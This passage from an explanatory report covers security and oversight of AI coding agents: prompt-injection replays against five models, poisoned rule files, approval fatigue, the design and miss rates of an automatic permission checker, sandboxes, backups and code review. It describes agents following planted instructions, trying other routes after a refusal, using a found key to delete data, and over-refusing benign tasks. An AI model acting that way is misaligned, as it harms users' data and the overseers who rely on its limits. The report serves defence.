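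But anyone can publish under an unused name on npm. If an attacker has noticed that models tend to invent this name and has published malicious code under it, the installation succeeds without the error message that was the studio's only protection, and the code can run immediately. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Checking that a package exists doesn't prevent the attack, so before installing a package, an agent should also check its age, its publisher and who else uses it.

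Attackers have long registered misspelled versions of popular package names and waited for typing mistakes. Invented package names may be more profitable to register because many agents run on the same few models and can repeat the same mistake. GitHub attributed 110 million pull requests to agents in September. If one in a million of them had installed the same invented package, the attacker would have had 110 victims that month.

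Checking the name wouldn't have helped anyone who installed the malicious versions of Nx or Cline, since both were genuine packages with long histories. A team can partly protect itself against both problems by letting its agents install only approved packages and versions.

### How well do models resist?

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models. Each model received the item as an agent would, along with imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out.

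| Model | Followed the attack, fully or partly | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Luna is the smallest and fastest of the five models. A team that wants to save money might well use such a model to sort every new report, and the agent that sorts reports is the first to read text from strangers. Seven of the eight attacks that worked on Luna targeted agents doing this job.

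When Opus gives no answer, the attack fails, but so does the task. Opus still refused six items after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible text must have set off some of the refusals. An attacker who can't control an agent might still be able to stop it from working, which would matter most if the text that triggers the refusal were in a file the agent reads every time. None of the models followed an attack once the hidden text was gone. But removing all hidden text would also delete projects' notes to their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only what outsiders wrote.

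Earlier tests had much worse results. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests in which poisoned rule files got 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot to run attackers' commands. Nakibly and Babo cite success rates of up to 84% for attacks of this kind. The models were older, but the use of rule files probably mattered too. An agent is supposed to obey a project's rule file, so a malicious line there looks much more legitimate than one in a stranger's bug report.

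The replay also used fixed attacks, while a determined attacker changes the wording when an attack fails. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviewed 18 defences and found that most stopped less than half of sophisticated attacks that adapt to the defence. Each model in the replay gave only one response per attack, so the test can't show what happens at later steps or after repeated attempts.

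Outsiders can easily repeat those attempts because opening an issue is free. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that rejects one message will probably reject a near copy. A hundred strange reports in one repository would also attract attention. But an attacker can send one report to each of a hundred projects, or test messages privately on the same model and post only the version that worked.

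A model that followed none of the 43 attacks in the replay might still follow others. One that follows 6.7% of such attacks would have a 5% chance of resisting all 43. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

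## Which technical limits reduce the harm an agent can do?

No practical number of tests can prove that a model will never follow a planted instruction, so a team also needs limits that hold when the model gets something wrong. A rule such as "never delete bookings", or Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, only makes a deletion less likely. An enforced limit is a check in a separate program that blocks the deletion whatever the model outputs.

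The yoga studio's developer could enforce this limit in the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, one line sets what the agent's account may do:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON bookings TO studio_agent;
```

The agent can now read, add and change bookings, but PostgreSQL blocks it from deleting a booking or removing the whole table. The developer should still include the rule in the agent's instructions, so that the agent spends less time attempting blocked operations.

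Some safeguards that look like technical limits may only be rules the agent is asked to follow. For example, Replit's users can ask the agent to draw up a plan and wait for approval before it builds anything. Replit says users can make this request in plain language without changing modes, and doesn't mention a technical control that would stop the agent from starting early.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs |
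|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credential | Actions outside its rights, and any use after it expires | Time to work out what the agent needs |
| Sandbox | Access to files and networks outside it | Some ordinary commands fail |
| Separate databases | Direct changes to live data during development | Extra steps at each release |
| List of permitted commands | Commands that aren't on the list | Constant upkeep |
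| Approval before an action | Whatever the approver recognises as harmful | Interruptions, or computing for an automatic approver |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but they show what needs repair | Storage, and another place from which secrets can leak |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Storage, and practice at restoring |

### Credentials

An agent with narrow rights can often still do harm. The studio's agent can't delete a booking, but it can overwrite every customer's name with a blank, which does much the same harm. The developer could allow changes only to the column that records whether a booking is cancelled. A mistaken agent could then still cancel every booking, but it couldn't erase the names. Each refinement takes time and may stop the agent from doing legitimate work, so developers are tempted to grant broad access instead.

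Key expiry helps mainly against theft. The attacker who copied transcripts from Cursor in October found working keys in them, and a key that lasted an hour would probably have been useless by then. But expiry can't prevent mistakes made while a key is valid, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. For cloud services, Cursor's *Secrets & Network* recommends short-lived identity tokens instead of stored keys. The agent's machine obtains a token signed by Cursor, and a service such as AWS checks the signature before granting access.

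Teams can store other credentials with Cursor in three ways. A Build Secret exists only while Cursor prepares the agent's machine. An Environment Variable is visible to the agent. A Runtime Secret is available to the agent's commands, but Cursor replaces its value with "[REDACTED]" in command results, transcripts and commits. A command can still use the secret, or send it to another website, without the model reading it. Anthropic offers "network secrets", which its cloud sessions can use without access to their values. A planted instruction might still lead the agent to misuse such a secret for anything the secret permits.

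According to Cursor's *Security overview*, a cloud agent can access only the repositories that the person who started it can access. This restricts a new employee's agent well, but an administrator's agent may have access to every repository.

### Sandboxes for files and networks

A sandbox confines each command an agent runs and every program that command starts. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* how Cursor built one for developers' own computers. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, an old Apple mechanism that the Chrome browser also uses. On Linux it combines two operating system features, one that blocks unsafe requests to the system and one that restricts access to files. On Windows it runs the Linux version inside a Linux system. The agent runs commands freely within the sandbox and asks for approval only when it needs to do something outside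 it, usually to reach the internet. Sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Many ordinary build and test commands need unexpected permissions, so an overly strict sandbox stops the work. Early on, Cursor's agents kept retrying the same blocked command. They recovered much better once the error message showed which limit had blocked it.

A sandbox also has to protect files that take effect outside it. Git, for example, can run a script from a project's "hooks" folder whenever the developer makes a commit, so Cursor blocks the agent from writing there. But the Mac settings that Betts and colleagues published let the agent write to the folder of project rules, so a misled agent could plant instructions there for later agents. A team should review changes to that folder as carefully as changes to code.

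Cursor's cloud agents run every terminal command without waiting for approval, so they depend even more on confinement. Each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to other agents' work. But the agent can reach the whole internet unless someone restricts it. A team can allow only Cursor's default list of sites plus any the team adds, or only the sites on the team's own list. Even the strictest setting leaves open Cursor's services and code-hosting sites such as GitHub, so an agent with a suitable credential might still post the studio's customer list in a public repository.

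One overly broad entry in the list of allowed network addresses can defeat the list's purpose. An agent needs access to only one Amazon storage address to upload screenshots. Cursor warns against a wildcard that allows every such address in the region, because an attacker can rent storage there too. A developer's personal network setting overrides the team's default unless the company has an Enterprise plan and locks the policy.

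Teams can vary these limits by environment, the prepared machine on which a cloud agent works. *Development environments for your cloud agents* (Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford) explains that secrets stored for one environment aren't available in another, so the studio could keep its live payment key out of the environment for routine work. Each environment also has a version history, which lets a team reverse a bad change to its setup, and an audit log that records who changed it. Going back to an earlier version doesn't restore a database that an agent damaged while working in the environment.

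Companies can also run cloud agents on their own computers, either on individual machines or in shared pools. Cursor's *Governed Cloud Agents for private code and internal services* lists patching, resetting and monitoring among the jobs Cursor does on the machines it hosts for customers. A company that hosts its own agents must do these jobs itself. It controls where its code is kept, but an agent inside its network may be closer to the systems it could damage.

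### Separate databases

Replit now keeps development and live data separate, so its agent can edit only the development database. When the owner publishes the app, Replit applies changes to the database's structure, such as a new column, to the live database. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner try the app on a temporary copy of the live system, and waits for approval.

This barrier would have prevented the agent from deleting Lemkin's live records directly, but it has gaps. If the agent renames the "phone" column to "mobile", Replit asks the owner to confirm that this is a rename, and deletes the customers' phone numbers if the owner doesn't. The owner may never have used a database. The agent also writes the published app's code, which can change live data. A nightly job meant to delete last year's bookings could delete this year's if the agent gets the date wrong.

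The separation covers only the databases that Replit manages. If the owner has connected a database from another company, the agent may be able to write to it through the stored connection. For most apps, the agent can also read live data through a read-only copy. This helps it investigate faults, but read-only access doesn't prevent leaks of data such as customers' phone numbers. Copying an older app also copied its database connection, so both versions used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after it announced the separation.

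### Permitted commands and approval prompts

A list of permitted commands is simple to enforce, but it is hard to tell from a command's name what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and build again. The command follows instructions in a project file, so in one project it deletes only the build files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history.

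Users also tend to write far too broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Between 24% and 48% of users, depending on how the company's percentages are read, had a rule that in effect allowed anything. For instance, permission to run any Python program includes permission to run one that deletes every file. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox rather than very detailed command lists, though users can still choose to approve every action.

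Approval has a different weakness, which is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it.

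The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of the testers were working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic, which promotes the automatic alternative, also has an interest in the result.

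Working developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't, even after the researchers accounted for how much each group used agents.

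Approval prompts fail partly because some tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it lets everything in the script run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns that agents look for another way to get the same result after a refusal, so rejecting one command may not stop them.

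People pay more attention to questions they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Asking for approval less often could therefore make it more effective, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cautions that this works only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

### Letting a second model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that permits or blocks each action. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check. For other actions, a quick first check favors blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's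 explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which may contain planted instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

The main argument for such a checker is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), however long the session had lasted. The testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so human approval would have added very little.

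Anthropic also reported that in March the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

An outside test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, then compared how often each product's checker blocked forbidden and permitted actions.

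| Product | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex | 7% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 20% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

None of the three checkers distinguished the two groups significantly better than chance. The difference from Anthropic's 89% probably comes from the type of mistake. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, such as a colleague's files. Their benchmark deliberately leaves requests vague. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human approver with the same information might have done no better.

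Stronger models didn't solve this. For Claude Code, the number of misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. Adding a sentence that stated the permitted scope did help, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to Alex. The checkers then approved between 8% and 26% of the forbidden actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, though this is still consistent with a true rate of about one run in 130. A clear rule can therefore prevent more forbidden actions than a better checker, even though nothing forces the agent to follow it.

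Another approach is to judge a command by its effects instead of its text. Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. A model then reads a report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool hid the harm, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. The method suits commands that affect only local files, since the sandbox can't test requests to outside services such as a live payment system.

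### An illustrative year

Suppose a company has 20 developers, each with an agent that runs 200 commands a day on 250 days a year. Together the agents run one million commands a year. If one in 100,000 would destroy live data, the company can expect ten such commands a year. The next table is illustrative and uses some detection rates from the studies above, but real commands would differ from those tested.

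| Protection | Share stopped | Destructive commands that run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Approval at the testers' rate | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Approval that catches half | 50% | 5 |
| Automatic approval at Anthropic's rate for dangerous commands | 89% | 1.1 |
| A credential without deletion rights | All deletions through that credential | 0 |

Even at an average of 1.1 destructive commands a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 67%. If the checker also blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, it will interrupt the agents about 4,000 times a year, or a little less than once per developer per working day. Manual approval would take more time, about 17 minutes a day for each developer at five seconds a prompt.

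A credential without delete rights works best because it doesn't have to recognise a bad command. It blocks every deletion attempted through it, but the agent might find another key, as one did at PocketOS, or overwrite data that it can't delete. A team should therefore first remove the rights an agent doesn't need, then require approval for the risky actions that remain.

### Logs and backups

Logs let a team work out what an agent changed, though they don't stop it from making changes. Cursor signs cloud agents' commits and keeps transcripts of their work, indefinitely by default. Keeping transcripts that long helps investigators but also leaves more data that could be stolen. Enterprise customers can also send records of logins and administrators' actions to a separate security system. Logs are most useful where the agent can't edit them. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu,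 Wermke and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

Backups need the same separation, because they provide no protection if one credential can delete both the data and its copies. Railway could restore PocketOS's data because it had copies at another site. Delaying permanent deletion also helps. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days, and the owner has to contact support to get it back.

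An agent on Replit can try a risky change on a copy of the project, and the user can discard the copy if the change fails. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes the system behind this reversible development, which combines instant copies of a project's files with versioned databases and isolated sandboxes. Storage systems usually make instant copies by starting the new version as a list that points to the same stored blocks as the old one, then storing a new block only when something changes.

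According to Replit, restoring a checkpoint brings back the files but not the database by default. The owner can choose to include the development database, but restoring the live database to an earlier moment requires a separate procedure. Neon, a database company, warns that restoring code without its database can leave an app with broken queries and mismatched data.

Running programs are harder to restore than files. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, explains that a saved container (a lightweight isolated environment) keeps edited files and installed packages but loses running services and open connections. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine can keep those too, but it is larger and slower to copy.

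Restoring a live database can also erase good data. Suppose an agent corrupts the studio's refund records at 9 a.m. and staff notice at 3 p.m., after 40 new bookings. Returning the whole database to its state before 9 a.m. would erase all 40. It is safer to restore the old version as a second database and use it to replace only the damaged records. Staff should practise this before they need it, since a backup that has never been restored may not work.

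### Harm that no rollback can undo

A rollback undoes changes only in the systems that hold the snapshot. If an agent sends customers' phone numbers and injuries to a stranger, the studio can cancel the credential but can't recall the information. If the agent wrongly emails 300 people that tomorrow's class is canceled, a second email helps only those who read it before making other plans. The studio also can't take back a payment on its own, and restoring yesterday's database may cause the site to repeat a mistaken refund because the record of the first one is gone.

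Payments and emails need limits that apply before they are sent. The studio could give its agent a trial key for the payment service that moves no real money, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that someone can stop them. Limiting the size of each payment isn't enough, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?*, this succeeded every time when no limit applied to the total, and never when one did. If the studio required approval only for refunds above $100, an agent could issue 50 refunds of $90, or $4,500 in total, without asking anyone. A daily cap of $500 on total refunds, enforced by the payment system, would stop it after the fifth.

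## Can people still review what agents produce?

A narrow credential can stop an agent from deleting the studio's bookings, but it can't show whether the agent wrote the cancellation rule the owner wanted. Teams have traditionally relied on code review for that. A second developer reads the change to look for faults and also learns how refunds work, so she can fix them when her colleague is away. Her approval records that a person decided to release the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes review as a quality check through which projects also share knowledge and settle who is responsible.

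AI reviewers can take over part of the search for faults, but the team can get a working knowledge of its own system only by reading or writing the code. A person can still be the one who approves each change, but the approval means little if they haven't read it.

### More code for each reviewer

Cursor's (2026) index of its users' work shows that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January, and that the median pull request has more than doubled in size. Cursor presents this as evidence that developers ship more, but it also means reviewers have more to read.

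Suppose a company runs 15 agents, and each produces one 300-line change a day, for a total of 4,500 lines. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 11 to 22.5 hours to read a day's output. A developer who spends two hours a day on review could read 400 to 800 lines, or one or two of the 15 changes. The reading rate is a rule of thumb that goes back to studies of human reviewers in the 2000s, including one at Cisco in 2006, and it may not fit agents' code.

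The best evidence on how a company copes is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had asked staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests, and by April 2026 the company had roughly done so. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

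| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of careful review stayed about the same as the number of pull requests tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so with the total tripled, their number rose about ninefold.

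The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability.

Reviewers' stated standards are much stricter than this company's practice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. The survey covered different people from the company study, but developers with twice as many changes to review may well lower their standards without deciding to.

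### How often a person reviews agents' work

Data from public GitHub is broader but less precise. Amplifying examined 120 pull requests with Cursor's mark that developers merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026. People had reviewed 77.8% of those in "significant" repositories, but only 35.8% overall. Amplifying's *Methodology* defines a repository as significant if an organisation owns it or at least ten users have starred it. A pull request counts as human-reviewed if GitHub lists a reviewer who is neither the author nor a bot, even if that reviewer only approved it without commenting.

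The 35.8% is 43 of the 120 pull requests. The higher figure is based on fewer pull requests, and could be 14 of 18 or 42 of 54. At 14 of 18, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 91%. The rates in two earlier samples fall within that range. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives 87.5% for significant repositories in May and early June, and Amplifying later found 70.7% in a sample that began in mid-July. The overall rate fell from 60% in the first of these samples to 40% in the second and then to 35.8%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the later samples may have contained more one-person projects, where nobody else can review the work.

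Amplifying also reports that only 7% of all merged Cursor pull requests had any review record, even from a bot. This is probably lower than the 35.8% because of how Amplifying draws its samples. The May–June sample took its 120 pull requests from 120 different repositories, so a project that merged hundreds of unreviewed changes counted only once. If the later sample was drawn the same way, 35.8% is closer to the share of projects that review agents' work than to the share of changes that people review.

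Like Amplifying's other counts, these figures leave out changes accepted in Cursor's editor and all work in private repositories, where companies probably review more. An agent's change also counts as unreviewed if a developer reads every line and merges it alone.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% received no review, and the paper's counts imply that people took part in reviewing only about 16%. These low figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular, because in projects with both kinds of author, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. The comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a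 failed check, compared with under 2% on people's work.

### Ways to reduce the reading

A team that can't review all its code can choose which changes to read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, a January 2026 study, uses a change's size and file types to predict how much review it will need. Those features predict how much discussion a change will cause, not how much harm it could do. The fault that exposed the studio's bookings, for example, was one missing condition in a short function. It is safer to sort changes by what the code touches and have a person review anything that involves payments, permissions or customer records. If such code made up a quarter of the 4,500 lines in the example, reading it would take about three to six hours a day.

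Asking agents for smaller changes doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review, and *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests took no less time to review or merge. Simpler changes may still improve reviewers' judgment. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers reviewing code revisions accepted more incorrect ones when the code was more complex. Labeling the code as written by AI or by a person made no clear difference.

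Test results and recordings let a reviewer check behaviour quickly, but passing tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, calculate that stricter tests reject 18.6% of the solutions from 39 agents that had passed a standard coding benchmark. Reviewers seem to know this. In the survey, 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves could be sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. For the studio, one such case would be a customer who asks for someone else's booking. A recording of a successful cancellation would not show what happens then.

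Reviewing the plan takes the least time. A plan for the cancellation button fits on a page, and the owner can correct the two-hour limit before any code exists. This leaves the important decision to a person and teaches the team something about the design. But a plan review can't show where the code departs from the plan. The experienced developers observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) wrote their own plans or revised the agent's, and still reviewed the output closely.

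### How reliable are AI reviewers?

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run their own tests. "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

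| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |

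About one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fails the strict ones. Out of 1,000 such changes, Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the 167 wrong ones, along with 48 of the 833 correct ones. Wrong changes would fall from 16.7% of all the changes to 8.8% of those Opus accepts. That improvement is worth 12 cents a review, but it doesn't justify merging every change Opus accepts.

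The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. The lead author works on a product that reviews agents' code, though these results do little to promote it.

The rate of false alarms also depends on what AI reviewers are asked to produce. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% under the fullest prompt. A team that asks for helpful comments as well as a verdict may therefore get more false alarms.

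AI reviews also influence the people who read them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals who started from an AI review kept 89% of its points on average. They concentrated on the places it had flagged and saved no time, because they had to check its comments. The model was GPT-4, so its comments were probably worse than today's, but better comments could make people less likely to look elsewhere. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews at Meta took 5.5% longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes for their own comments, because they felt obliged to check the fixes as well. The delay disappeared once Meta showed the fixes in full only to the code's author.

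### Why two models are less than two checks

If one AI reviewer misses 45% of faults, a team might hope that a second would leave only 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. That calculation assumes the second reviewer does as well on the faults the first one missed as on any others. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose 30% of all faults are invisible to both models, perhaps because both were trained on the same flawed examples. If each model misses 45% of all faults, it must miss about 21% of the remaining ones. If those misses are independent, the share of all faults that both models miss is 30% + 70% × 0.21², or about 33%.

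| Relation between the reviewers | Second misses, of the faults the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45% | 20% |
| Some shared blind spots | 74% | 33% |
| Identical blind spots | 100% | 45% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated, more strongly between models from the same developer and between more accurate ones. The errors of two of the best models are therefore less independent than those of two mediocre ones, though the better pair may still catch more faults.

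Song (2026) measured the benefit of adding a second model as a reviewer in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the Claude model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

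A second model can make code worse if it is allowed to rewrite it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models solve 116 programming problems and then review each other's solutions without running them. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of correct GPT-5.5 solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%, but review by GPT-5.5 lowered the share of correct Claude solutions from 91.4% to 82.8%. Testing both the original and the revised version would catch many cases where review breaks a correct solution.

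Giving the reviewer different information may help more than changing the model. If the two-hour limit appears nowhere in the repository, two models from different companies can both read the code and find nothing wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for this reason that an AI reviewer needs a specification from outside the code to check the code against. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. The studio's owner could provide an independent source by writing down the cancellation policy before the agent starts.

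### People who can't read the code

A Replit user who doesn't program can't review the code but can still review the app. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that apps with a visual interface suit such users, because they can easily judge what the app does even when it would be hard to build. ("Vibe coding" popularly means making software by prompting, with little attention to the code.) *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one of its co-authors, a primary-school teacher, built an app for managing school trips. She wrote the specification, tested the result and got its bugs corrected without expert help, although the tool made significant mistakes. But she was an enthusiast who had just completed a course on AI, so her success doesn't show what a typical user would achieve.

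| Question about the studio's site | What the owner can judge | What the platform must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the cancellation policy? | Nearly all of it, better than a programmer could | Whether the agent asked about unclear rules |
| Does the button work? | The pages and phones she tries | The combinations she doesn't try |
| Can one customer see another's data? | The simplest case, with two test accounts | Every route to the database |
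| Does the code expose a password or key? | Almost nothing | All published code |
| Could a change destroy data? | Whether she still needs the data | Which changes would remove it |

Warning inexperienced users about the risks of AI-written code won't enable them to check it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software with AI, from non-programmers to professionals. All the groups recognised the limits of AI-written code, but their ability to evaluate and debug it depended on experience. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that some users leave the checking to the AI that wrote the code. Researchers watched one user paste 31 error messages in a row back into the tool.

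The platform therefore has to make the safe choice the default. For instance, it could let each customer read only their own records unless the owner deliberately changes that, and refuse to publish an app that breaks the rule. It should also ask questions the owner can answer without technical knowledge, such as "Should customers be able to see each other's injuries?", rather than asking them to approve a database access policy.

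### Does relying on agents weaken reviewers?

Even professional reviewers may understand code less well when they didn't write it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers solved one short task by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both solutions. When checking the code they had written themselves, participants found 11% more of the errors and worked 20% faster. They had finished programming sooner with AI, but they lost some of the time they had saved when they had to check the code.

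Agents may widen this gap, because users write even less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who pasted in the task description or automatically accepted edits understood their code the least. Students with weak programming knowledge submitted games as accurate as those of stronger students, so a manager couldn't have told from the finished games alone which students were able to review the code.

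AI that helps people read code seems to do less damage. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants scored almost the same on a comprehension quiz with AI help (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23). But they reacted 11% more slowly in a test of mental load when they used AI, so the help didn't make the work easier.

All these experiments measure how well people understand a particular piece of code, not how skilled they are. The closest evidence on skill is a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Of 52 developers who had to learn something new, those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. A single learning task can't show whether experienced developers lose skill after years of using agents.

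The usual reply is that agents spare programmers some kinds of work, as earlier tools did, and that programmers now need different skills, such as describing a job precisely and dividing it among agents. Some evidence supports this. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported finding and fixing bugs about as often with AI as without it, though they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. The study of vibe coding proficiency found that writing skills predict success, but so does achievement in computer science. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, prior knowledge of web programming also strongly predicted how well the agent's users understood their code.

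The new skills therefore seem to add to the old ones more than replace them, at least for anyone who has to review what agents produce. Developers who learned to program before agents arrived already have the old skills, but newcomers still have to learn them. A team can help by having newcomers write some changes by hand, or explain an agent's change to a colleague before approving it.

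## Who is responsible for what an agent ships, and who controls the tool?

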